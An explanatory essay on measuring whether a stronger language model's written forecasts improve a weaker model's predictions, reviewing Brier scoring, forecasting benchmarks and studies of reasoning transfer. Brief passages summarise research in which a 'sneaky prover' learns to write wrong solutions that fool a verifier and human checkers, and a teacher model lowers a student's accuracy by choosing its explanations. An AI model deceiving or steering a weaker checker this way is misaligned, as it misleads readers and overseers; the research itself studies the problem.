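# Whether a stronger language model's written forecasts help a weaker model predict, and how to measure it

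## What the experiment is and what the text can carry

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of putting probabilities on future events, such as an election result or a cut in interest rates, and later checking them against what happened. People have done this in organised tournaments for years, and large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too. A model can give its forecast as a single number or write several pages that set out the evidence, work towards a probability and defend it.

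Those pages might help someone who forecasts less well. One way to test this is to show the pages to a second, usually weaker, model and see whether its predictions improve. The *writer* is the model that produces the text, called the *written forecast*, and the *reader* is the model that reads it and then gives its own probability. If the reader improves, it may have followed the argument, picked up a useful fact, or copied the writer's probability. Published forecasting studies have tested parts of this experiment, but none seems to have tested exactly this setup.

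### One question, two answers and a score

The experiment begins with a question that will have a yes-or-no answer on a known date. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has many such questions. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) generate questions from public data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least a tenth by the resolution date, and ask each one at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years.

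Each question's wording has to specify in advance what counts as a yes. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander asked a human superforecaster, a person with a record of exceptional accuracy, a question about the common cold. Her answer ranged from 5% to 10% depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. If writer and reader understand a question differently, the written forecast can change the reader's prediction just by clarifying what the question means.

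The experimenter first gives the reader only the question and the date, and records its probability, say 60%. The writer produces a written forecast on the same question. The experimenter then gives the reader the question again with this text attached and records a second probability. Unlike a human reader, a model has no memory of an earlier session unless someone feeds it back in, so the experimenter can put the second request to a fresh copy that isn't influenced by the first answer. Once the question resolves, the experimenter scores both probabilities against the outcome.

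The usual measure is the Brier score. For a stated probability *f* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

(*f* − *o*)²

and over many questions one takes the mean. Lower is better. Suppose the reader said 60% alone and 30% after reading, and the event did not happen. The first answer scores 0.60² = 0.36 and the second 0.30² = 0.09. The reader gain, which is the first score minus the second, is 0.27. Had the event happened, the same two answers would have scored 0.16 and 0.49, for a gain of −0.33. A single question therefore tells us almost nothing about the text. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens, and that is the natural mark for knowing nothing.

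The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. If the chance of the event is *p*, the expected score of a forecast *f* is *p*(*f* − 1)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the penalty for missing *p*, which a good written forecast can reduce. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which does not depend on *f*.

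Differences between serious forecasters on this scale are small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier report on its benchmark, superforecasters led the best LLMs by 0.017 Brier points after adjusting for question difficulty. The institute equated that gap with about a year of LLM progress, so an average reader gain of 0.02 would be worth having.

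Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the events to which it gives 70%, about 70% happen. Similarly, a later Astral Codex Ten post says that a 95% prediction should be wrong 5% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster informative. If three events in ten happen, someone who says 30% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who sorts the same events into two equal groups, and correctly gives 10% to one and 50% to the other, is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.17. A text may help a reader tell likely events from unlikely ones, or it may only make an overconfident reader more cautious, which would lower the reader's Brier score without teaching it anything about the event.

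### A probability, some facts, an argument and a tone

Take an invented question, put on 1 March: will a country's parliament give final approval to a ports bill by 30 June? The reader knows that the government has a majority and says 60%. The writer then supplies this:

> The chance of approval by 30 June is about 20%. The upper house received the bill on 24 February and rises for the summer on 12 June, which leaves just over fifteen weeks. Of eleven comparable bills since 2010, three (27%) got through committee in that time. The bill must then pass a floor vote on which the two coalition parties disagree, and I estimate the chance of that at roughly 70%. The chance of both is 0.27 × 0.70, or about 0.19. There is no serious path to passage before the recess.

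The 20% is the easiest part of this to use. The reader can adopt it outright, or average it with its own estimate to get 40%, without considering what the text says about ports or parliaments. This works well if the writer is usually right, and it would work just as well if the writer had given only the number.

Results from ForecastBench show that a weak forecaster can improve a lot when given only a number, without any reasons. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and its operators run their own baseline models on these twice, once with the market's price in the prompt and once without. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, compares 2,916 matched pairs over 30 runs. It uses the benchmark's Brier Index, on which a constant 50% earns 50 and a perfect forecaster earns 100. The models score 51.5 without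 the price and 68.1 with it, which corresponds to a fall in Brier score from about 0.24 to about 0.10. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so on average the models would have done better to copy it. A market price sums up many people's views and may be more accurate than any one writer's forecast, so the size of the effect may not carry over to this experiment.

The date of the recess and the count of three bills in eleven are facts. A reader that had assumed parliament would sit right up to the deadline now counts eighteen fewer days, and might lower its forecast to 45% by its own reasoning. A news search would have had the same effect. This kind of improvement comes from the writer's research and is no evidence of its judgement. Facts can also be wrong, and a reader that cannot look things up cannot tell whether there were eleven comparable bills or six.

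The reasoning connects the facts to the number. The bill faces two hurdles, past bills give a rate for the first, and the chance of clearing both is the product of the two chances. The reader may have known about the committee and the vote but based its forecast only on the government's majority. Once it has the steps, it can use its own figures. If it gives the bill a 50% chance in the floor vote, it gets 0.27 × 0.50, or about 14%. It can also adjust the 27% because eleven bills is a small sample, and end up above 20%. The reasoning is also the part most likely to help the reader forecast a different bill.

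The last sentence adds no evidence and conflicts with the forecast, since a one-in-five chance is a serious path. A reader that goes by the tone might drop to 5%. Suppose that 20% was right. By the formula above, the expected score is 0.16 at 20%, about 0.18 at 5% and 0.32 at the original 60%. The tone makes the reader's forecast worse than 20% would have been, but the reader still does far better than it did alone, so an experimenter who looked only at the average gain would count the text a success. The experimenter therefore needs a separate test of whether a text informs or only persuades. To separate the other parts, the experimenter needs control conditions in which the reader gets some of them without the rest.

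Real written forecasts mix the same ingredients. Alexander also gave his question about colds, whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, to an AI forecaster made by the company FutureSearch. In five minutes and for $8, it produced an answer of 7%, with four reasons and 212 sources. Some of the text was fact, such as that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that fifty years of vaccine work had failed. The main argument was that several requirements (the science, the timetable, public uptake and even the measurement) would all have to be met. The language was also emphatic, with the biology described as "brutal" and the bar as "extraordinarily high". A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. The two numbers are close to each other and to the human superforecaster's, but nobody can score any of them until 2040.

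### Why the reasons matter when the numbers are already good

There was less to learn from a model's forecast in 2024, when Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters clearly beat the best LLM (p < 0.001) and that leading models did roughly as well as the median member of the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, which ranked highest, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean that the test found no significant difference, which does not show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

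The human scores in that comparison are old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters' scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the main point, which is that its statistical link between 2024 and the present gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

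Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem because its professional forecasters and its bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of the best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September 2026, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. The Hindustan Times, which reported the result, adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that a four-month cup cannot test forecasts over years.

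On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems and the best people now perform too similarly to rank. The same has not been shown for longer horizons or for conditional questions (what happens to X if this policy passes?), which Astral Codex Ten lists among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

A good record is not enough to make a forecast usable. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, argues that people making decisions need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. How much this matters depends on the customer. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds have been the quickest buyers, and a trader may be content with an accurate number. The forecasting company Mantic has also worked for the British government and supplies a large American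 company with scenarios for regulation in its sector. An official who has to defend a policy needs reasons as well as a probability.

The case for publishing a forecaster's reasons is strongest on questions that its track record doesn't cover. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement had backed heavily. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He remained hopeful because he thought such a treaty was probably outside the kind of question these systems are good at. He may be right, but scores on other questions can't settle that, so a reader can only examine the argument behind the forecast.

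Reasons can also show where a number came from. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market. In its rationale for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so anyone who already knew the market price had little to learn from the forecast. The probability alone would not have shown this. But a stated reason may not be what produced the number, especially in systems that combine several models' forecasts. And the Hindustan Times counts an explicit explanation as useful for *persuading* decision-makers, but an explanation may well persuade them even when the forecast is bad.

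Testing whether written forecasts help less expert people is slow and costly with human readers, because each can read only so many long texts carefully and cannot forget one to answer again without it. A weaker model can answer hundreds of questions, with and without the text, for very little money. Having one model read another's reasoning is also useful in practice. In Cassi's system, an LLM analyses the reasoning behind several models' forecasts before it produces the final one, though the Forecasting Research Institute reports no separate score for that step.

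How well a weaker model stands in for a person is uncertain. It may know far more facts than a layman but reason worse. If so, the facts in a text would help it less than they would help a layman, and the reasoning might help it more. The model also has no movement to defend, whereas Alexander had one when the answer was 1%.

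## What weaker models gain from stronger models' reasoning on problems with known answers

Researchers have tested whether stronger models' reasoning helps weaker ones solve problems in mathematics, science and logic, where answers can be checked immediately against a key. The weaker models usually do better with the reasoning than without it. But the models that solve the most problems don't reliably write the most useful reasoning.

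### Reading a solution in instalments

Many recent models write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models. The problems included 5,000 from mathematics competitions (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from law-school admission tests (LSAT). The main readers were two much smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which was explicitly trained to produce traces.

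The researchers split each trace into sentences and gave the reader the first three, then the first six, and so on to the end. Each time, the reader continued from where the text broke off and gave an answer. The researchers placed the trace in the reader's own reply, as if the reader had written it, whereas a reader would receive a written forecast as someone else's text. They counted only traces that had led the writer to the right answer.

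The result is a curve of the reader's accuracy against the portion of the trace it has seen. *First-order transfer utility* is the average height of that curve. If μ(*x*) is the readers' mean accuracy after the first *x* per cent of a writer's traces, measured at *n* points (normally 50, at intervals of 2%), then

first-order transfer utility = (1/*n*) Σ μ(*x*)

In a simplified example with only four points, if accuracy is 20%, 30%, 50% and 90% after each quarter of the trace, the value is 47.5%. If accuracy is 20% after each of the first three quarters and 90% after the last, the value is 37.5%, although the complete trace is just as useful.

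*Second-order transfer utility* measures how evenly the help is spread. For each trace, the researchers find the point at which the reader first answers correctly. If *h*(*x*) is the share of traces whose first success comes at point *x*, then

second-order transfer utility = −Σ *h*(*x*) log *h*(*x*) / log *n*

This is the entropy of the first successes divided by its largest possible value. With four points, it is 0 if every first success comes at the same point, 0.5 if the first successes divide equally between two points, and 1 if they divide equally among all four. A low value can mean that one sentence accounts for the successes, perhaps because it contains the answer.

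Both measures leave out the reader's accuracy with no text, so neither is a reader gain. Phi-3-Mini solved about 21% of MATH problems unaided, and its first-order score on MATH averaged 53% across the 12 writers. The 32-point difference overstates the benefit, because the 53% covers only problems that the writers had solved, which are probably easier.

### Accuracy says little about usefulness

Roytburg and colleagues give these figures for seven of the writers on MATH. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

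| Writer | Writer's accuracy | Mean length | First-order utility | Second-order utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% | 84.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% | 78.0% |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 34.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 610 | 40.1% | 89.5% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% | 73.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 52.8% | 87.2% |

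OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model across the three problem sets but ranked eleventh of twelve in first-order utility. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth in accuracy and second in utility. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 did well on both measures, so a model can be both accurate and helpful.

The researchers conclude that more accurate models tend to write reasoning that helps weaker models less. They report a rank correlation of −0.39, on a scale where 1 means that two orderings agree and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. That figure pools 36 combinations of writer and problem set. The writers were most accurate on MATH, where the readers' scores were lowest, so some of the correlation reflects the difference between maths and science questions. Within each set, the correlations calculated from the published values are only about −0.25 for MATH, −0.13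 for GPQA and −0.06 for LSAT, and with 12 writers none of these is distinguishable from zero. The paper's narrow confidence interval (−0.42 to −0.36) comes from resampling traces, so it ignores the uncertainty of having so few writers. The data support only the weaker claim that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its reasoning will help a weaker model.

Length is a better guide to first-order utility, with a correlation of 0.68, perhaps because concise writers leave out steps that they don't need but the reader does. After the researchers controlled for length, the ranking of writers correlated with the original ranking at 0.73 over all the data, but only at 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA, so length may explain much of the ordering on those two sets. Answer leakage, where the text gives away its conclusion, also matters for some writers. Without the portions that already contained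 the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking dropped from first to sixth on MATH. Changing the reader made less difference to the ranking.

The researchers tested whether reward models, which score a text's quality and serve as judges in training, could identify useful reasoning without having a weaker model read it. For individual traces, the correlation between the reward models' scores and first-order utility ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. At least for these reward models, a high score did not indicate that a weaker model could use the text.

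### How much of the gap an explanation closes

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), an older experiment, includes the missing baseline. A "student" model explained and answered each question by itself, then answered it again with a "teacher" model's explanation in place of its own. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test; GSM8k, a set of school maths problems; and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps. One StrategyQA question asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar.

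The researchers tried to keep the answer out of the explanations. For the first two sets, the explanations consisted mainly of relevant facts, and the researchers checked up to 100 of them by hand. For GSM8k, the student got only the first step of the solution.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share of the gap recovered, which is the reader's improvement divided by the difference between the writer's and the reader's unaided accuracy.

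| Task | Reader and writer | Reader alone | Reader with explanation | Writer alone | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large, Flan-T5-XL | 58.5 | 63.0 | 68.1 | 46% |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-65B | 61.1 | 69.4 | 77.6 | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | Flan-T5-Large, Flan-T5-XL | 84.8 | 89.7 | 92.4 | 65% |
| GSM8k, first step only | LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B | 9.6 | 12.3 | 16.5 | 39% |

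The models are old and very weak by present standards, and several scores varied by two or three points from run to run, so the shares of the gap closed are rough. Explanations without the answer closed around half of the gap on StrategyQA. Explanations written by people helped even more, raising LLaMA-7B's score to 81.2%, above what the far larger LLaMA-65B scored on its own. But those people were explaining why a known answer was right, which a forecaster cannot do.

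LLaMA-65B's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.1% when it had to use explanations from the weaker LLaMA-7B in place of its own. A model given a written forecast can still reason for itself and ignore the text, so a weaker writer's forecasts might harm it less.

The average gain also combines many answers that the explanations corrected with many that they made wrong. Saha and colleagues tested having the teacher explain only the questions where its help would do the most good, judged by the student's actual confidence in the right answer. With Flan-T5-Large as the student, accuracy on StrategyQA peaked at 81%, against 58.5% with no explanations and 63% when the teacher explained every question. This implies that the explanations corrected the student on at least 22% of the questions and misled it on at least 18%. In practice the teacher could not select questions this well. When it had to predict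 the student's confidence without knowing the right answers, and could explain only one question in five, choosing carefully added at most two points.

A teacher can also use the same method to lower the student's accuracy. When the teacher began with the questions on which it expected its explanations to help least, the student's accuracy had fallen to chance by the time the teacher had explained 60% of them, even though the explanations were ordinary. In a separate test, the researchers had the teacher imitate examples with false facts and wrong answers, and the resulting explanations lowered the student's accuracy by only 2 points compared with honest ones. This doesn't show that models are hard to mislead, since a more capable writer could produce much more convincing falsehoods.

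In the results so far, the student had an explanation of the question it was answering. To test whether explanations also help on other questions, the researchers added explained examples to LLaMA-7B's prompt, two at a time over five rounds. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%. When the examples had answers but no explanations, it reached 59%, so the extra examples account for most of the rise. When the student wrote the explanations itself, its accuracy fell as they accumulated.

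### Training a writer to be easy to check

Saha and colleagues left the writer largely unchanged, but one can also train a writer to produce reasoning that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In their method, a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers repeat the training in rounds so that the verifier keeps encountering new attempts to fool it.

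During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also gave the solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, these people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The first result suggests that a small model can stand in for a human reader when training a writer. The second shows that the same process can produce wrong solutions that are more convincing to people. Both provers are rewarded for convincing the verifier, and their goals differ only in whether the solution should be correct. A forecast writer trained only on how far it moved its reader's prediction would be rewarded for persuasion whether or not its forecasts were accurate.

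The 2026 legibility study builds on this game but drops the adversary and measures finished models without training them. Roytburg and colleagues also describe two other 2026 papers on transfer. Pal and colleagues examined what happens when weak models receive another model's reasoning, but did not compare large reasoning models as writers. Lee and colleagues used transfer as a training objective, which improved the trained models' capabilities, but they did not show whether the models' reasoning became more legible.

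### When rationales add nothing or do harm

Adding explanations to worked examples does not always help a model solve new problems. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) showed models eight worked maths examples before each new task. In one version, each example had a wrong solution, a correct step-by-step solution and a rationale by GPT-4 that explained the mistake. Another version left out only the rationales. Across seven models and four sets of problems, the models did better on average without the rationales.

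The differences were sometimes small. Llama 3 70B solved 92.8% of new GSM8K problems with the rationales and 93.3% without them. The gap was larger when it had to repair a wrong solution to a competition problem, which it did 21.8% of the time with the rationales and 26.5% without them. Showing mistakes did not always help either. Command R solved the most new GSM8K problems, 63.1%, when its prompt contained only the correct solutions.

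This result can be reconciled with the gain that Saha and colleagues found from explained examples, because every prompt in the later experiment included a full correct solution, so even the models without rationales had reasoning to learn from. Alazraki and colleagues removed only the commentary on an error, which the models could apparently work out for themselves. When models were asked to write such rationales, human graders gave nearly the same scores to those that had seen GPT-4's and those that had not. The rationales in the prompts also concerned different problems from the one the model had to solve. The result is therefore a reason to avoid padding a prompt with explanation, but only weak evidence against giving a reader an argument about the question it has to answer.

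Training a model on rationales differs from giving it a rationale to read when it answers, because training changes the model's parameters and the model must then produce its own reasoning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on rationales by GPT-3.5 and compared it with the same model trained on answers alone. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks, which included judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. They raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four maths tasks.

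The researchers then looked at 100 questions that the rationale-trained model got wrong and the answer-trained model got right. The rationale-trained model's reasoning was faulty in 75 of them and only restated the problem in 23. These errors show that the model failed to produce good reasoning, but not that it would have failed to use good reasoning written by another model. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without training it, having it answer with and without its own rationales, and again the rationales did not help on some tasks.

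Their results on calibration may matter more for forecasting. Training on answers alone made the model badly overconfident, and rationales reduced that overconfidence. On the five tasks with the largest improvement, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 51 percentage points to 6. The researchers measured confidence by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed, so part of the improvement may arise simply because a model that reasons first gives more varied answers.

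### Why a forecast is different

Someone who can't solve a maths problem can often still check a solution, because each step either follows from the last or doesn't. Roytburg and colleagues tested this ability in their weak readers by asking each one to judge whether a trace was correct. They averaged each reader's success rates on correct and incorrect traces, so guessing would score 50%. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini scored 87% when another model had planted the error and 79% when the error was the writer's own. On GPQA, it scored 57% and 54%. The researchers say this is because scientific reasoning rests on facts that a small model doesn't know and can't derive from the text.

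The same reader nevertheless seemed to benefit from reasoning about science. Phi-3-Mini alone answered 27% of GPQA questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. It averaged 57% while reading traces that would end in the right answer and 22% while reading traces that would end in a wrong one. The questions with wrong traces were probably harder, which would explain some of the difference, but the reader evidently depended on the writer being right and could barely distinguish right traces from wrong ones.

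Written forecasts are closer to GPQA than to MATH in this respect. In the ports bill example, a reader can check the multiplication but not the facts behind it.

Even a reader with every fact could not check whether a bill will pass. A correct solution to a maths problem always gives the right answer, but a sound forecast of 80% should miss one time in five. Experiments on forecasts therefore cannot discard the stronger model's failures, as several of the experiments on problems with known answers do. Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer utility on correct traces, and Zhu and colleagues trained only on rationales that had led to the right answer.

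Suppose an experimenter filtered 100 well-calibrated forecasts of 80% in the same way, keeping only the 80 whose events happened. On those 80, a reader that went to 100% after every text would get a perfect Brier score of 0, while a reader that stayed at 80% would get 0.04. On all 100 questions, the first reader would do worse, scoring 0.20 against the second's 0.16. Filtering by outcome would reward overconfidence, so the experimenter has to keep the forecasts that missed.

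## What has been measured in forecasting

No published forecasting study seems to have tested whether a stronger model's written forecasts help a weaker model predict. In the closest studies, the writing and reading models are about equally capable, the reader gets a probability without an argument, or the reader is a person.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) scores combinations of different models in which one gathers information from the web and another gives the final probability. The second model receives research without a finished argument, which is closer to a collection of facts than to a written forecast.

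### Models that read each other's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, come closest to the full design. They gave 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models at the time. The models worked in groups of three. Each wrote a rationale and a probability, read those of the other two, and then forecast again. Before the second forecast, the researchers asked each model whether the others had raised anything new and whether their reasoning was convincing, and told it that it need not change its answer.

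Each group contained either the three different models or three copies of one model. The researchers also gave the models background notes, which an LLM had compiled from Metaculus comments. In half of the conditions all three models had the same notes, and in the other half each had a different part. The table gives the Brier score of the group's median forecast before and after the models read each other's work.

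| Group | Background notes | Before | After | Gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.171 | 0.177 | −0.007 | 0.12 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.169 | 0.170 | −0.001 | 0.90 |

Different models seem to have helped each other a little, while copies of the same model did not. The evidence is thin, because only one of the four results is significant (p = 0.014) and Schneider and Schramm did not correct for making four comparisons. A common correction would require p to be below 0.0125, which that result narrowly misses.

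The researchers scored the median forecast, so the gain can't have come from every model just moving towards the median, which would have left it unchanged. But other kinds of copying could have changed it. Suppose the three forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%, which average 30%. If each model moved halfway to that average, the forecasts would become 20%, 25% and 45%, and the median would rise from 20% to 25% without any model having considered an argument. The study had no number-only condition, in which the models would have seen each other's probabilities but no text, so it can't show how much copying contributed to the gain.

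The background notes probably contributed little. Models with more notes did not make significantly better forecasts in the first round, although when Schneider and Schramm read the rationales, those written with more information seemed better and often cited facts that looked relevant. The models may still have learned facts from each other that came from their training.

The three models also weren't exactly equal. In the groups of copies, Gemini's first-round forecasts were clearly less accurate than those of the other two, although each model answered a different third of the questions. The paper reports only the median for the mixed groups, so it doesn't show whether Gemini gained the most from reading GPT-5's and Claude's forecasts. Schneider and Schramm have released their data, so someone may be able to find out without rerunning the experiment.

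A model can also read its own earlier writing. In *ForecastGym* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash repeatedly forecast the same events as they approached. Keeping notes improved the steadiness of its forecasts more than their accuracy. Rereading all the evidence each time worked about as well but took roughly twice as much input (19.5 million tokens against 9.5 million). A written forecast might similarly save a reader from reading everything the writer read. It might also pass on the writer's mistakes, since errors in the notes could persist.

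### A supervisor that reads ten forecasts

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a forecasting agent search the news independently, and each writes out its reasoning and a probability. As in Cassi's system, a model then reads all the forecasts and produces the final answer. To test how much this supervising model contributes, the researchers compared three kinds of supervisor with a simple average of the ten probabilities, using questions from ForecastBench.

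| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast, chosen at random | 0.1199 |
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads the ten and gives its own probability | 0.1168 |
| Simple mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor reads the ten and searches for more evidence | 0.1125 |

The supervisor that only read the forecasts did better than a single forecast by about 0.003, but worse than the mean of the forecasts. After inspecting the supervisors' reasoning, Alur and colleagues concluded that the supervisors gave too much weight to outlying opinions. An experimenter who compared this supervisor only with a single forecast would conclude that reading the arguments had helped, and would miss that averaging the numbers would have helped more.

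Having the supervisor pick the best forecast worked hardly better than choosing one at random. In a separate comparison in the same report, the random choice scored 0.1182, slightly better than the supervisor's pick. Perhaps the supervisor couldn't recognise a good argument, or ten runs of the same agent differ mostly by chance, so their arguments give little reason to prefer one forecast over another.

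The quality of a single argument may say little about whether the forecast is accurate. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used GPT-4o to score the reasoning in rationales from forecasting tournaments. The scores correlated with accuracy at only 0.19 for individual forecasts, but at 0.51 for forecasters, whose scores combine many rationales. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.54. A reader could therefore learn something about a writer's general ability from a collection of its forecasts, but much less about whether to trust a particular one.

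The most successful supervisor looked for points on which the ten forecasts disagreed and searched for evidence to settle them, for example by checking how often similar events had happened. It replaced the mean with its own answer only when it had high confidence in the change. The supervisor that only read had no such rule, so the difference between the two supervisors' scores could come from the new evidence or from keeping the mean in doubtful cases. The most successful supervisor beat the mean by only 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these scores.

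### A better forecast without any text

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested how a model's forecasts change when it sees a better forecaster's number and nothing else. They used 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. Four openly available models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, answered the questions both with and without seeing that forecast first. The models did not search for news.

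Seeing the number improved the models' Brier score from 0.1017 to 0.0979, a reader gain of 0.0038. The outside forecasts scored 0.0757 after a statistical correction, so the models closed only about 15% of the gap. Yet the average distance between their answers and the outside forecasts fell by 43%, from 12.6 percentage points to 7.2. If every answer had moved 43% of the way, the models would have closed at least 43% of the gap, so they apparently moved least on the questions where their own answers hurt their score most.

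The researchers' main interest was in whether a model can improve a forecast that someone already has. If *g* is the outside forecast and *f* is the model's, one can combine them as

*g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

where λ sets how far to move from the outside forecast towards the model's. If a market says 70% and the model says 55%, a λ of 0.13 gives 68%. The *combination value* is the largest improvement in the outside forecast's Brier score that any one λ can achieve over a set of questions. With *o* for the outcome and E for an average over the questions, it works out as

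combination value = (E[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *o*)])² / E[(*f* − *g*)²]

This is large if the model's forecast tends to be below the outside forecast when the outside forecast is too high, and above it when it is too low. A model can do this even if it is less accurate overall. The best single model in the study scored only 0.0946, worse than the outside forecasts' 0.0757, but combining all four models with the outside forecasts improved the score to 0.0732.

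When the models saw the outside forecast first, the combination value fell 53%, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Copying the outside forecast can produce such a fall. A model that always copies it adds nothing, because *f* − *g* is always zero. If a model copies it on a random half of the questions and keeps its own answer on the rest, both averages in the formula halve, and so does the combination value.

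If the model instead moves the same fraction of the way on every question, the combination value doesn't change, because a larger λ exactly reverses the move. The models must have moved unevenly, or changed their answers in other ways, and lost some of their useful disagreement. Tiwari and colleagues say their figures are consistent with imitation but do not prove it was the only cause.

A reader of full written forecasts could show the same pattern. Its predictions would improve, but they would be less useful to someone who already had the writer's, because the reader would rely less on its own judgement.

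### People with a good or a bad assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran a similar experiment with human readers. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the number of commercial flights on 31 December and the price of a dollar in roubles. Participants could question an LLM assistant as they worked and ask it for its own estimates.

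Two of the assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models. The first was prompted to reason like a superforecaster. The second, which the researchers call the noisy assistant, was prompted to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a much weaker model that was prompted not to give forecasts.

Each person's error was the distance between their answer and the true value, put on a common scale for all six questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the noisy one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was not significant (p = 0.391).

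When the researchers asked both assistants for direct answers, the noisy one had the larger error on all six questions. For example, its estimate of how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe was 471% too high, while the other assistant's was 20% too high.

Much of the noisy assistant's apparent success came from a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, which measures the computing power used to run the currency's network. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, which is a much smaller number. Users of the noisy assistant made this mistake less often and gave far higher answers, which were closer to the truth. Without that question, the average error was 0.67 in the control group, 0.47 with the noisy assistant and 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant, which then had a significant lead (p = 0.024). However, the researchers decided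 to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so this result needs a new test.

Even without the Bitcoin question, people with the noisy assistant made errors about 29% smaller than the control group's. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model helps people think, even if its forecasts are poor. The assistant may also have helped by telling people roughly how large the answer should be. Its estimate of the number of flights a day was 46% too high, but that would still help someone who had no idea whether there were five thousand or five hundred thousand.

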